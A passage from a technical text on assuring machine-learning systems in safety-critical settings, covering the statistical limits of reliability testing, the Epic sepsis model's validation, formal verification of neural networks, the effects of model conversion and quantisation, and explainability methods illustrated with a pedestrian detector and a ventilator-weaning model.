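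In the invented audit of the pedestrian detector, 6 misses among 9,000 pedestrians in rain would have been too many to claim a 99.9% detection rate with 95% confidence, even if nobody had removed any pictures. The observed miss rate was below the 0.1% limit, but a detector with a true miss rate of 0.13% would miss 6 or fewer one time in 20. The claim would have required at most 3 misses.

These numbers also apply separately to each condition. In a test of 30,000 cases, a condition that makes up 1% of them has only 300. If the model fails on none of those, the team can rule out failure rates above about 1 in 100 for that condition, but not lower ones. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 in each of the 72 cells of the landing example would take more than 2 million independent cases, so a team usually has to keep its strictest limits for the conditions where a failure would do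 most harm.

### Why testing alone cannot reach the highest levels

Testing can show that a system meets some of aviation's failure-rate targets. Level C's limit of 1 failure in 100,000 flight hours requires about 300,000 hours of testing without a failure, which 100 copies of a system could complete in about four months of continuous running. By the same calculation, Level A requires 3 billion hours, which would take the 100 copies more than 3,000 years.

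In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, written at NASA in 1993, Butler and Finelli consider a system with a 1 in a billion probability of failing during a 10-hour mission. A tester running one copy would wait 1,141,550 years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would still be 114 years.

The first of three possible ways around the problem is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement using a reliability growth model. In one experiment, removing six bugs cut a program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to 0.08%. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 bugs had been removed, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

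Tests can also be run faster than real time. Butler and Finelli accept that this works for a system that rarely has to act. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, about 1.3 years of testing could be enough. A flight control system handles ten or more inputs a second, so running the tests faster saves little time.

Developers could have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If the versions failed independently, two programs that each failed once in 10,000 cases would fail together once in 100 million. Butler and Finelli object that nobody can show by experiment that such versions fail independently at these rates. The same objection applies to two networks trained on the same images.

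Their argument concerns conventional software, but it applies equally to a learned model because it treats the program as a black box. The same tension appears in the industrial standard IEC 61508. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at its strictest level, but acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

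Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, returned to the problem 20 years after making a similar argument. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that such tests make other doubts more important, such as whether the test equipment and the program that judges the answers can be trusted. If there is a 1% chance that a simulator misses a whole class of failures, even 3 billion successful runs cannot give more than 99% confidence that those failures are rare. For a camera system, the simulator would also have to produce realistic pictures.

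Littlewood and Strigini deny that they ever proposed a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000, on what testing can show. What a team can show depends on the system and the available evidence. Meanwhile, the protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor was required to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a limit 100 times stricter than the one for Sizewell B two decades earlier.

### Adding evidence from before the test

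The calculations so far ignore anything known about the system before the test. Bayesian methods start from a prior, which expresses how likely each failure rate seemed beforehand, and update it with the test results. However, an assessor may choose a convenient prior that the evidence does not support. In conservative Bayesian methods, the assessor states only a few beliefs, and the method assumes the worst about everything else.

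*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) considers an expert's claim about a failure probability. Suppose the expert is 99% confident that a system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 uses. In the worst case, the system always fails if the expert is wrong, so the probability of failure on the next use could be as high as 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01, or about 0.011, which is 11 times the expert's figure.

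Testing soon rules out the most extreme possibilities. One passed test, for example, shows that the system does not always fail. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes how assessors combine test results with a partly specified prior, such as some confidence that a program has no faults. A learned model has faults, but an assessor could have some confidence that its failure rate is very low.

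Suppose that earlier evidence justifies 90% confidence in a rate of at most 1 in 100,000. The team wants 95% confidence in a rate of at most 1 in 10,000. The least favourable prior puts 90% of the belief at exactly 1 in 100,000 and the other 10% just above 1 in 10,000. After n tests without a failure, the worst-case odds that the model meets the target are about

9 × e^(0.00009n) to 1

The team needs odds of 19 to 1, which takes about 8,300 tests instead of 30,000.

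This meaningfully reduces the testing needed, but it doesn't overcome Butler and Finelli's objection. If every rate in the example were scaled down to make the target 1 in a billion, the team would still need about 830 million tests. The team could avoid testing altogether by starting with 95% confidence in the target, but then the whole claim would depend on whatever justified that confidence. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) extends these methods to the worst-case probability that software will run without failing in future. That is closer to what an operator wants to know, but the assessor still has to defend the prior.

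### The Epic sepsis model

All these calculations assume that the test cases come from the same conditions as the cases in service. A model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, illustrates the risk of using a figure from one setting in another. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sold the model to hospitals across the United States. Andrew Wong, Erkin Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021).

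Epic had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. The area is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who does not, so guessing gives 0.5. The Michigan researchers measured 0.63, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.62 to 0.64. That interval is too narrow for chance to explain the difference.

Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model missed 1,709 of them, giving a recall of 33%, and raised alerts for 18% of all stays. Its precision was 12%, so doctors would have had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis. These counts imply an accuracy of about 80%, compared with 93% for a program that never raised an alert.

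Epic replied that the researchers had not allowed for the tuning a hospital needs to do before using the model. In 2022 the news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model, adopting a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before use.

The original model could still be useful in some settings. In a randomised trial in an American emergency department, Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues found that patients whose doctors and pharmacists saw its alerts received antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner. No one could have predicted this from the area under the curve, which does not measure how staff respond to alerts.

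A later study at Michigan, by Fahad Kamran and colleagues (2024), examined the timing of the original model's predictions. When they counted only predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, the area under the curve was 0.62. When they also excluded predictions made after doctors had begun to suspect sepsis and order treatment, the model did no better than guessing. Some of its apparent accuracy probably came from hospital records that already reflected the doctors' suspicions.

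## Testing robustness and checking the version that is actually deployed

A measured error rate applies only to inputs like those in the test and to the exact model the team tested. In service, the camera adds noise, the weather produces pictures unlike any in the test set, and the car's computer usually runs a converted copy of the model. The team also needs to know how the model behaves when its inputs change, and whether the copy still behaves like the original.

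### Three things to vary

Standards use the terms "stability" and "robustness" differently. Galibert and colleagues explain that EASA uses "stability" for ordinary inputs and "robustness" for adverse ones, while the ISO/IEC standards on AI tend to use "robustness" for both. In practice, a team can vary the training, make small changes to the inputs, or test the model in bad conditions.

To test the stability of training, the team trains the model several times with different random seeds, or with a different tenth of the data left out each time, and compares the results. In an invented example, the models from five runs all detect more than 99.9% of pedestrians, but they detect 99%, 97%, 99%, 88% and 98% of wheelchair users. This spread suggests that the training pictures of wheelchair users are too few or too similar, so even if the team releases one of the good models, the next retraining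 may produce another bad one. Besides the usual training log, the team should keep the score in each condition for every run, including the runs it discards.

The team applies small changes to each test picture, such as sensor noise, slightly different brightness and image compression, and counts how often a correct detection disappears. The team should record the kind and size of each change and why that size is realistic, for example because the camera's maker specifies that much noise.

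Random noise is a fairly weak test because its effects mostly cancel out. A colour picture of 52 by 52 pixels contains 8,112 brightness values. If a neuron adds these up with weights of equal size, the worst combination of small changes moves the sum about 90 times (the square root of 8,112) as far as typical random changes of the same size. Engineers can search for bad combinations with a program that repeatedly adjusts the picture in whatever direction lowers the detection score. If the search finds none, a better one might still succeed, so the team should record how long and how thoroughly it searched.

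Galibert and colleagues sort disturbances to images by level: pixel, domain, object, scene and scenario. For the pedestrian detector, examples might be, in the same order, noise, night-time, a person half hidden by an umbrella, a crowd, and a child running out from behind a bus. The team can gradually worsen a condition such as rain on the lens until the model no longer meets its limit, then record where that happened and what the car should do beyond that point. The team should also try inputs that only a fault would produce, such as a black image or the same image repeated for ten seconds. For conditions nobody has listed, the system may also need a monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs in service.

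### Proving a property for every input in a region

A test checks one input at a time. In formal verification, engineers state a property that the outputs must have for a whole set of inputs, and a program called a solver searches the set for an input whose output violates the property. If the solver finds one, it returns that input as a counterexample. If it shows that no such input exists, it has proved the property. It may also run out of time before doing either.

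Much of this work concerns networks whose neurons add up their weighted inputs and replace any negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) explains its method with a network of two such neurons, and the following example is a variant of that network.

The input x is a car's distance in metres to the right of the centre of its lane, and is negative when the car is to the left. One neuron computes a = ReLU(x) and the other computes b = ReLU(−x). The output y = a + b is the size of the steering correction in degrees. The output must never exceed 2.5 when x is between −1 and 2.

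The simplest method, interval bounds, follows the lowest and highest possible values through the network:

- x lies between −1 and 2, so a lies between 0 and 2.
- −x lies between −2 and 1, so b lies between 0 and 1.
- y = a + b therefore lies between 0 and 3.

The upper bound of 3 is above 2.5, so it doesn't prove the requirement. The bound is too high because a is 2 only when the car is on the right, and b is 1 only when it is on the left. The solver can tighten the bound by splitting the range at zero. For x between −1 and 0, a is zero and y is at most 1. For x between 0 and 2, b is zero and y is at most 2. So y is at most 2 over the whole range, which proves the requirement. If the limit were 1.5 instead, the solver could return x = 1.8 as a counterexample.

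Each split fixes whether a neuron is active or outputs zero. A network with 300 neurons has up to 2^300 combinations of these states, a number with 91 digits, so a solver can't check them one by one. Katz and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Solvers are still useful in practice because good bounds often rule out huge numbers of combinations at once.

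### The ACAS Xu study

Before 2017, dedicated tools handled only very small networks, such as ones with a single layer of 10 to 20 hidden neurons. Katz and colleagues extended the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities, to deal with ReLU. Their solver, Reluplex, starts with values that may break the ReLU rule at some neurons and repairs them step by step. It splits a neuron into its two cases only when it needs to.

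Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex on 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 neurons, receives five numbers about the positions and movements of two aircraft, and chooses one of five pieces of advice. They proved, for example, that a network always advises "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away, and never does if it is close and on a collision course. They also proved that small changes to certain inputs would not alter the advice.

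The study became a standard test for later solvers. The test has ten properties, four of which apply to all 45 networks and six to one network each, for a total of 186 problems. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the original run times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds each, usually in only a few seconds.

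The tools proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47. Each counterexample is a specific encounter in which a network violates the property. Engineers can replay the encounter and judge how dangerous it is.

### What current tools can handle

Eleven teams entered 13 tools in 2026, compared with the eight teams reported by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 94% of the 3,373 questions in the main part of the competition. This figure doesn't predict how it would do on a new network, because the people who propose the questions choose their difficulty. Some of its results were:

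| Network | Size | Property | Proved | Counterexample | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 parameters | The advice suits the encounter | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000 to 262,000 parameters | The estimate responds sensibly to sensor readings | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | The answer stays the same when pixels change slightly | 0 | 36 | 9 |
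| Object detection (YOLO) | Reduced version, for pictures of 52 × 52 pixels | The network still finds the object when pixels change slightly | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Photo classification (VGG-16) | 138 million parameters | The answer stays the same when one, some or all pixels change | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The difficulty depends on the size of the region as well as the size of the network. If the pixels can change only a little, most neurons stay on the same side of zero, and the solver has few cases to check. This helps explain why a tool can prove a property of a network with 138 million parameters but fail on much smaller ones.

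The traffic sign networks correctly recognised 82% to 96% of German signs in ordinary tests, but the solver found counterexamples to 36 of the 45 stability properties and proved none. High test accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a network is stable.

Solvers are software and can be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. Vibecheck, which came second, gave no such answers, although its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

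Engineers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a false proof is harder to notice. On a set of small vision transformers (image networks with a design borrowed from language models), one tool reported proofs for all 200 questions, while α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 123. The first tool may be better at this task, or some of its proofs may be false. Ladner and colleagues warn that this set may not expose faulty proofs, because its designers had removed most of the pictures with known counterexamples. In the longer term, the organisers want solvers to produce written proofs that a separate program could check. Until then, a team that relies on a solver instead of a required test would probably have to qualify it under DO-330 or confirm its results with another tool.

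### Why most proofs are local

Most of the image properties in the table concern a small region around one chosen picture. If each of the 8,112 values in a 52-by-52-pixel picture can stay the same or move one step up or down, the number of pictures in the region has more than 3,800 digits. Testing could not cover them all, though they would all look the same to a person. A proof for this region does not apply to a picture in which the pedestrian has taken one step to the left.

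Another set of 100 properties in the competition concerns indoor robots whose cameras move slightly. Tools proved 93 of them, but the movements are about a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree.

To prove that a network meets the real requirement, engineers would need to write that requirement as a formula. They can write "the other aircraft is close and on a collision course" as a few inequalities, because the network receives distances, angles and speeds, but nobody can write inequalities on pixel values that pick out exactly the pictures containing a pedestrian. Such inequalities would already be a perfect pedestrian detector, so there would be no need to train one.

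One way around this is to put a second network in front of the first. In one set of 21 properties, a generator network draws a road scene from five numbers, including the distance to the vehicle ahead, and the network under test estimates that distance from the picture. The solver can then check whether the estimate is right across a range of distances. The best tools proved 8 of the properties and found counterexamples to 12. Such a proof means more than one about slightly altered pixels, but it covers only the pictures that the generator can draw.

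Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, though this lowers its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, one such network classified 84% of test pictures correctly. For 66% of the pictures, a solver could also prove that the answer would stay correct if each pixel value changed by up to 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. A network trained for changes of up to 8 classified 57% correctly, and the solver could prove only 35% robust to changes of that size. Proofs of this kind are far from able to support a requirement to find 99.9% of pedestrians.

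### What MLEAP and Collins Aerospace found practicable

In MLEAP, Galibert and colleagues similarly report that current methods can mostly verify only local properties, except for some models with few inputs. They consider formal methods suitable for checking the stability of a trained or converted model, and for checking whether a system can ever reach a particular state (reachability). They don't recommend these methods for checking the stability of training, because the training algorithm is probably too large to analyse.

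They recommend statistical tests for the stability of training and for exploring rare combinations of conditions, but not for reachability, which needs stronger guarantees. They would consider field trials mainly for less critical systems, because such trials are practical but give less confidence. In 2024 most formal tools were still academic, though a few industrial products were starting to appear.

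MLEAP's main recommendation is to combine methods. For example, a team could test samples from across the operational design domain, then use a solver to check inputs near the cases where the model came closest to failing. The researchers tried combinations on aviation, space, car and healthcare systems, and concluded that developers can apply EASA's requirements on stability and robustness in practice.

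EASA also studied formal methods with Collins Aerospace in a joint project called ForMuLA, which reported in 2023. Collins has since kept a realistic example in the competition: three networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last, using 400 to 800 input values from sensors over time. Ladner and colleagues describe its three kinds of property:

- If 2 to 16 of the inputs change by between 5% and 40%, the estimate must stay within a set range.
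- If readings shift by 5% to 20% in one direction, the estimate must move in the expected direction.
- If the readings lie in given ranges, the estimate must lie in a stated range.

Seven tools answered all 62 questions in 2026. The property about direction is especially useful because engineers can derive it from physics. For example, they know that a reading that indicates more damage should not lengthen the estimated life, even if they don't know the correct estimate. Engineers check the first two kinds of property only around readings from the test set, but the third can cover wider ranges. The results suggest that formal verification is already practical for networks of moderate size whose inputs have a physical meaning, though the pedestrian detector is not such a network.

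### Why the converted model needs its own evidence

Engineers usually train a model on powerful graphics processors and then convert it for a smaller computer. EASA calls the converted version the inference model. Cima and colleagues describe how even a simple conversion can change the results. The two computers may use different programs for the same operation, and these may treat the edges of a picture or interpret a setting differently. The programs may also encode the input differently. If one expects colours in the order red, green, blue and the other expects blue, green, red, the converted model will receive pictures with red and blue swapped.

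Engineers often also simplify the model to save time and memory, for example by pruning, which removes the weights or neurons that seem to contribute least. In one experiment that Cima and colleagues cite, researchers cut a network's arithmetic by about 30%, and its error on CIFAR-10 fell slightly, from 6.75% to 6.60%. This average error does not show whether the network got worse on some kinds of picture.

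Quantisation stores each number with fewer bits. Engineers choose a range from α to β and divide it into equal steps of size

s = (β − α) / (2ⁿ − 1)

where n is the number of bits. With 8 bits and a range from −2 to 2, each step is about 0.0157. A weight of 0.3 is 19.1 steps, which rounds to 19 and becomes 0.298. If one unusually large weight forces the engineers to extend the range from −12 to 12, the step grows to 0.094. The weight of 0.3 then becomes 0.282, and every weight smaller than about 0.047 becomes zero.

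Suppose that the pedestrian detector recognises wheelchairs mainly through many of these small weights. With invented figures, the test results before and after quantisation might be:

| Pedestrians | In the test | Missed by the trained model | Missed by the converted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| On foot | 98,000 | 68 | 55 |
| In a wheelchair | 2,000 | 2 | 25 |
| All | 100,000 | 70 | 80 |

The overall detection rate falls only from 99.93% to 99.92%, which still supports the 99.9% requirement with 95% confidence. For wheelchair users, it falls from 99.9% to 98.75%, so the car misses more than 12 times as many of them as before.

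The team can learn more by comparing the two models' answers pedestrian by pedestrian. Suppose the converted model misses 24 wheelchair users whom the trained model found, and finds one whom the trained model missed. If conversion were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least this bad would happen about once in 1.3 million trials, so chance is a very poor explanation for the difference.

Hu and Prakash warn that quantising or pruning a model after training introduces unknown risks, and they want developers to check the result with a measure that suits the application. For the pedestrian detector, that would be a separate detection rate for each group and condition. Cima and colleagues suggest making such changes during training where possible. In quantisation-aware training, the program simulates the rounding while it adjusts the weights, so the model can partly adapt to the lost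 precision. The team then tests a model that already includes most of the effect of that lost precision.

### When a property carries over

Cima and colleagues set out how closely two versions of a model must agree before evidence about one applies to the other. If they give the same output for every input, every property of one version's outputs also holds for the other's. It is rarely possible to prove that the outputs are identical, since even adding numbers in a different order can change the rounding.

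If the outputs of the trained and converted models never differ by more than a fixed amount, some properties of the trained model still hold after conversion, once that difference is allowed for. For example, if the trained landing network misplaces a runway edge by at most 3 pixels and conversion moves the result by at most 1 pixel, the converted network is wrong by at most 4. The same reasoning can extend a formal proof to the converted model. If a solver has proved that a pedestrian's detection score stays at least 0.05 above the threshold throughout a region of inputs, and conversion changes the score by at most 0.03 anywhere in that region, the converted model's score stays at least 0.02 above the threshold, so it also detects the pedestrian.

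If the two versions agree only on average, as in the wheelchair example, the team can't assume that any particular group is safe. Comparing the versions on test pictures also can't establish a limit on how much their outputs differ across all inputs. For small networks, a solver may be able to prove such a limit, because the competition's new file format lets engineers state properties that involve two networks at once.

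Even a proof about the converted network may not exactly match how the network behaves on a computer, because many solvers assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round. Ladner and colleagues report that an input very close to the boundary of a property can count as a counterexample on one system and not on another.

### Tests on the target computer

The team can avoid much of this difficulty by measuring the converted model directly. Cima and colleagues point out that most generalisation guarantees do not depend on how the developers obtained the model. The team can therefore run the converted model on the test set, using the target computer, and base its guarantee on those results. It should still compare them with the trained model's results, because an unexplained difference may indicate a conversion error.

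The target computer may be slow at processing large data sets, but this is often manageable. At 30 pictures a second, it would take under an hour to process 100,000 pictures. The evidence should include:

- the differences that the team allowed, set before the comparison
- scores for both versions in every condition and for every group
- a list of the cases where the two versions gave different answers, with an explanation of the dangerous ones
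- the largest difference in any output, and the input that caused it
- the results of repeating the robustness tests on the converted version
- the longest processing time and the greatest memory use, with the conditions in which they occurred

The detector's longest processing time matters more than its average. At 30 pictures a second, the computer has 33 milliseconds for each picture. Suppose the detector takes 20 milliseconds on average but 90 in a crowded street. At 50 km/h, the car travels almost another metre in the extra 70 milliseconds before it can start to brake. The network usually does the same amount of arithmetic for every picture, but the software that merges overlapping boxes has more to process in a crowd. The team should therefore time the system on its most crowded pictures, with the computer hot and all its other programs running.

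Memory use is easier to predict. A model with 25 million weights needs 100 megabytes at 32 bits per weight and 25 megabytes at 8 bits, plus space for intermediate results. The team still has to measure peak use on the target hardware, because other programs share the memory and the detector may fail if memory runs out.

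## Using explanations as safety evidence

A model can pass every test described so far for the wrong reason, like the detector that recognised the hospital's paving instead of wheelchairs. Engineers hope to find such faults by working out how a model reached its answers.

### Why explanations might be central

In the 1990s, American researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) reports that a neural network was the most accurate. But another model, made of readable rules, had learned from the same records that patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment lowered their risk. A model that used this pattern to send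 them home would have put them in danger. The researchers decided not to use the neural network on patients because it had probably learned the same pattern, and nobody could see what else it had learned.

Accuracy tests could not have revealed this fault, because the asthma patients in the test records had also received intensive care. The case is good evidence that understanding a model can expose dangers that other evidence does not. However, the researchers found the fault by reading a simpler model, not by explaining the network.

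Explanations may also make up for some of the lost traceability. A reviewer who can't trace the wheelchair requirement to particular weights can at least check whether wheelchairs affect the detections. *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (2019), a Schloss Dagstuhl seminar report, includes a contribution on self-driving cars that proposes the motto "Explainability first!", at least from the viewpoint of external safety assessors. But the contribution mainly calls for developers to explain why the whole system is safe, and an explanation of how a model reached one output could only be a small part of that.

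An explanation can suggest where to look for the cause of a failure. If a car brakes on an empty road and the explanation points to a poster of a person, engineers know which pictures to collect next. Users may also need explanations to decide whether to act on an output.

In *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024) reviewed the research on self-driving cars and concluded that explainable AI is fundamental to meeting the requirements for AI in driving. They identified five uses: models that people can interpret by design, simpler models that imitate a complex one, monitoring, explanations that accompany an output, and validation. A review like this can't show that a car would be less safe without explanations.

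### EASA's two kinds of explanation

EASA calls explainability a key property of any safety-related AI system and defines it as giving people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how the system produces its results, in suitable detail and at a suitable time. The right detail and timing depend on the audience, so EASA treats explanations for engineers, authorities and investigators separately from those for people using the system in operation.

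For the first group, the developer lists everyone who needs explanations, works out what each of them needs, and documents the methods that will provide it. At a minimum, the explanations should clarify the link between inputs and outputs and help people detect remaining bias and unintended behaviour. An explanation can cover the whole model or a single output. For an image network, an engineer might help explain the whole model by finding the images that most strongly activate one part of it, or make a heatmap to explain a single detection.

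EASA also wants the system to give a level of confidence in its outputs, check that its inputs lie within the operational design domain, and record what it does. Investigators need the input image to explain why a network missed a runway, for example, so the records must let them reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs before an accident. On an aircraft, the records must be stored in a memory that survives a crash.

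Explanations in operation are for pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers. How much explanation they need depends on what the system does. If it only improves the display of nearby aircraft, EASA considers the existing rules on cockpit design sufficient. If it recommends an airport for a diversion, the pilot needs enough information to judge the recommendation, such as the weather data behind it and how the system weighed fuel against delay. A fully autonomous flight has no user to receive explanations, but engineers and investigators still need them.

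The timing of an explanation also matters. The system should tell the crew before it lowers the undercarriage, because lowering it changes how the aircraft flies. In an emergency, a long explanation could take up time the pilot needs for flying, so it may be better to give it afterwards. EASA also wants users to be able to request more detail.

A good explanation should sometimes lower the user's trust in the system, and EASA gives the example of one that warns of a malfunction. A safety claim that relies on such explanations, for instance that pilots will notice most of the bad recommendations, is about people as well as the model. The developer needs a trial with pilots to support it.

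EASA does not let explanations replace other evidence. It regards learning assurance as a prerequisite, because explanations are of little practical use without confidence in the model's performance. But it accepts that the W-shaped process may not make a complex network's inner workings transparent enough, so it has separate objectives for explainability.

### Dividing a score among the inputs

Feature attribution divides a model's output among its inputs. Suppose, with invented figures, that the pedestrian detector gives a score of 0.90 to a wheelchair user outside the hospital. The team hides parts of the picture and runs the detector again:

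| Visible in the picture | Detection score |
|---|---|
| Neither wheelchair user nor paving | 0.10 |
| Wheelchair user only | 0.30 |
| Paving only | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.90 |

Together, the wheelchair user and the paving raise the score by 0.80. The wheelchair user adds 0.20 if revealed first (0.30 − 0.10), but 0.30 if revealed after the paving (0.90 − 0.60). The average, 0.25, is its Shapley value, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, who devised this way of sharing a joint gain among players. The paving adds 0.50 if revealed first and 0.60 if revealed second, so its Shapley value is 0.55. The two values add up to 0.80, and more than two thirds of that comes from the paving.

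With 25 inputs there are about 34 million combinations to try, so programs such as SHAP usually estimate the values. Somebody also has to choose how to hide an input, because covering the paving with a grey patch may give a different result from replacing it with grass.

A heatmap does much the same for every part of a picture. One method, RISE, covers random parts of the picture thousands of times and records how the score changes. Other methods calculate the gradient, which is how much the score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. This can fail when the score is already at its maximum. If a picture contains five clues and any two are enough for a full score, slightly changing one of them has no effect, so the gradient is zero for all five, as if none of them mattered. DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks, avoids this by comparing the input with a chosen reference input.

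The team could make a heatmap for every picture in the test set and calculate what share of the highlighted area lies on the pedestrian. It could then examine the pictures with the lowest shares and report the results separately for wheelchair users.

### Concepts, counterfactuals and training examples

A heatmap shows which pixels in a picture were important, but a person still has to guess what about them mattered. In concept-based analysis, engineers test a particular concept, such as "wheelchair". They run pictures with and without wheelchairs through the network and compare the numbers in one of its inner layers to find a direction that roughly corresponds to the concept. They then calculate, for many other pictures, whether moving the inner numbers slightly in this direction would raise the detection score. They can test other concepts the same way, such as "hospital paving", but only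 if somebody thinks of them.

A counterfactual is a changed version of an input that makes the model give a different answer. For example, a detector that finds a pedestrian in a street scene might miss the same pedestrian in a darker coat. Programs usually search for the smallest realistic change that alters the answer, and the larger that change has to be, the more robust the model appears. Users can also learn from counterfactuals what would have to be different for the system to give another answer.

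Another method looks for the training examples that most influenced an answer. The obvious way is to remove one example, retrain the model and see what changes, but with 100,000 examples the team would have to train 100,000 models. Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining. For a training example z and a test example t, the calculation is

influence of z on the error for t = −g(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

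Here g is the gradient of the loss, which describes how the error on an example changes as each weight changes. H describes how sharply the total training error curves around the final weights. A positive result means giving z more importance in training would have increased the error on t, so z harmed this answer.

This method comes closest to restoring traceability, because it connects an answer to particular training pictures through the weights. However, it gives only an estimate, and only for one answer at a time. For a model with 25 million weights, the matrix H would have 625 trillion entries, so programs have to approximate it.

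Developers can avoid much of this work by choosing a model that people can read. A logistic regression has a single weight for each input, and a decision tree is a series of questions, so an expert can examine the whole model for rules like the one about asthma. This gets harder as the number of inputs grows, and it doesn't suit camera images, because no one could interpret a separate weight for each of a million pixels.

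The following table gives a claim that each method could support, using the detector and the car's braking software as examples:

| Method | Safety claim | What the team would still have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Detections depend mainly on the person and not on the surroundings | The same is true in all operating conditions |
| Heatmap | This detection came from the person | The picture is typical |
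| Concept-based analysis | Wheelchairs affect the score and hospital paving does not | No untested concept has a dangerous effect |
| Counterfactuals | Small, realistic changes do not hide a pedestrian | The search did not overlook a smaller change |
| Influential training examples | The team has found the bad training pictures behind a known error | Retraining without them removes the error |
| Readable model | The braking rules agree with expert knowledge | The rules work well enough in tests |

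Engineers can confirm a counterfactual by running the model on it. Confirming that a heatmap reflects what the model computed is much harder, and an unfaithful heatmap could support a false claim.

### Taking patients off a ventilator

*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) applies several of these methods to a medical model and uses the results in a safety argument. The model concerns intensive care patients who breathe through a tube connected to a ventilator. Doctors may have to reinsert the tube urgently if they remove it too early, but leaving it in too long prolongs the patient's suffering and may lead to pneumonia.

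The safety requirement was that the model must predict readiness in a timely way. This is much vaguer than a requirement to find 99.9% of pedestrians, and doctors may disagree about the right moment for a particular patient. Jia and colleagues think explanations are especially useful in such cases, because clinicians can judge directly whether the model uses sensible factors. In aviation engineers' terms, such a check is closer to validation than to verification.

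The data came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records from a hospital in Boston. The model used 25 inputs, such as heart rate, age and ventilator settings, to predict whether a patient would be ready to have the breathing tube removed within the next hour. Jia and colleagues compared six types of model by the area under the curve. A convolutional neural network scored 0.92, logistic regression 0.83 and a decision tree 0.81. The researchers chose the network for its performance and accepted that they would need separate methods to explain it.

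The researchers first used explanations to decide which patients to train on. Some patients had needed the breathing tube again within 48 hours, perhaps because doctors had removed it too soon, so a model trained on their records might learn to recommend removing it too early. The researchers trained one network with these patients and one without, and found little difference in accuracy. They then picked a test patient on whom the two networks disagreed. The network trained without these patients correctly predicted that the test patient should stay on the ventilator, while the other predicted that the patient would be ready to come off it within the hour.

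Influence functions showed that 3 of the 15 most harmful training examples for this prediction came from patients whose tube removal had failed. The most influential examples from such patients were more often harmful than helpful, so the researchers left these patients out. The decision is medically plausible, but the evidence for it comes from one test patient, and the other network may have been right about others. Comparing the two networks on every patient they disagreed about would have been a stronger test and would not have needed an explanation method.

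The researchers then checked whether the chosen network relied on sensible information, using DeepLIFT and averaging the results over the whole data set. The most important inputs were how sedated the patient was, the share of oxygen in the air supplied, the ventilator's mode and two measures of airway pressure. Ethnicity, gender and age had almost no influence on average, although this doesn't rule out a large effect in a few patients. The ranking agreed with clinicians' expectations and with a published checklist for taking patients off ventilators.

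Jia and colleagues treat this agreement as support for the model, but a network could also score well by detecting that doctors are preparing to remove the tube. Doctors choose the ventilator mode, and they reduce sedation and pressure during these preparations. The Epic sepsis model seems to have picked up signs of doctors' suspicions in a similar way. Such a network would add little to what the doctors already knew, yet its ranking would still look sensible. The researchers could check which interpretation is right by testing predictions made before the preparations began.

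They also looked for counterfactuals for one patient, a 78-year-old woman who the network predicted should stay on the ventilator. A score above 0.5 means ventilation should continue.

| | Actual record | Counterfactual 1 | Counterfactual 2 | Counterfactual 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial of breathing unaided | No result | Completed | Completed | Completed |
| Ventilator mode | As recorded | Changed | Changed | Changed |
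| Pressure at the end of a breath | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Other changes | None | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Network's score | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.36 |

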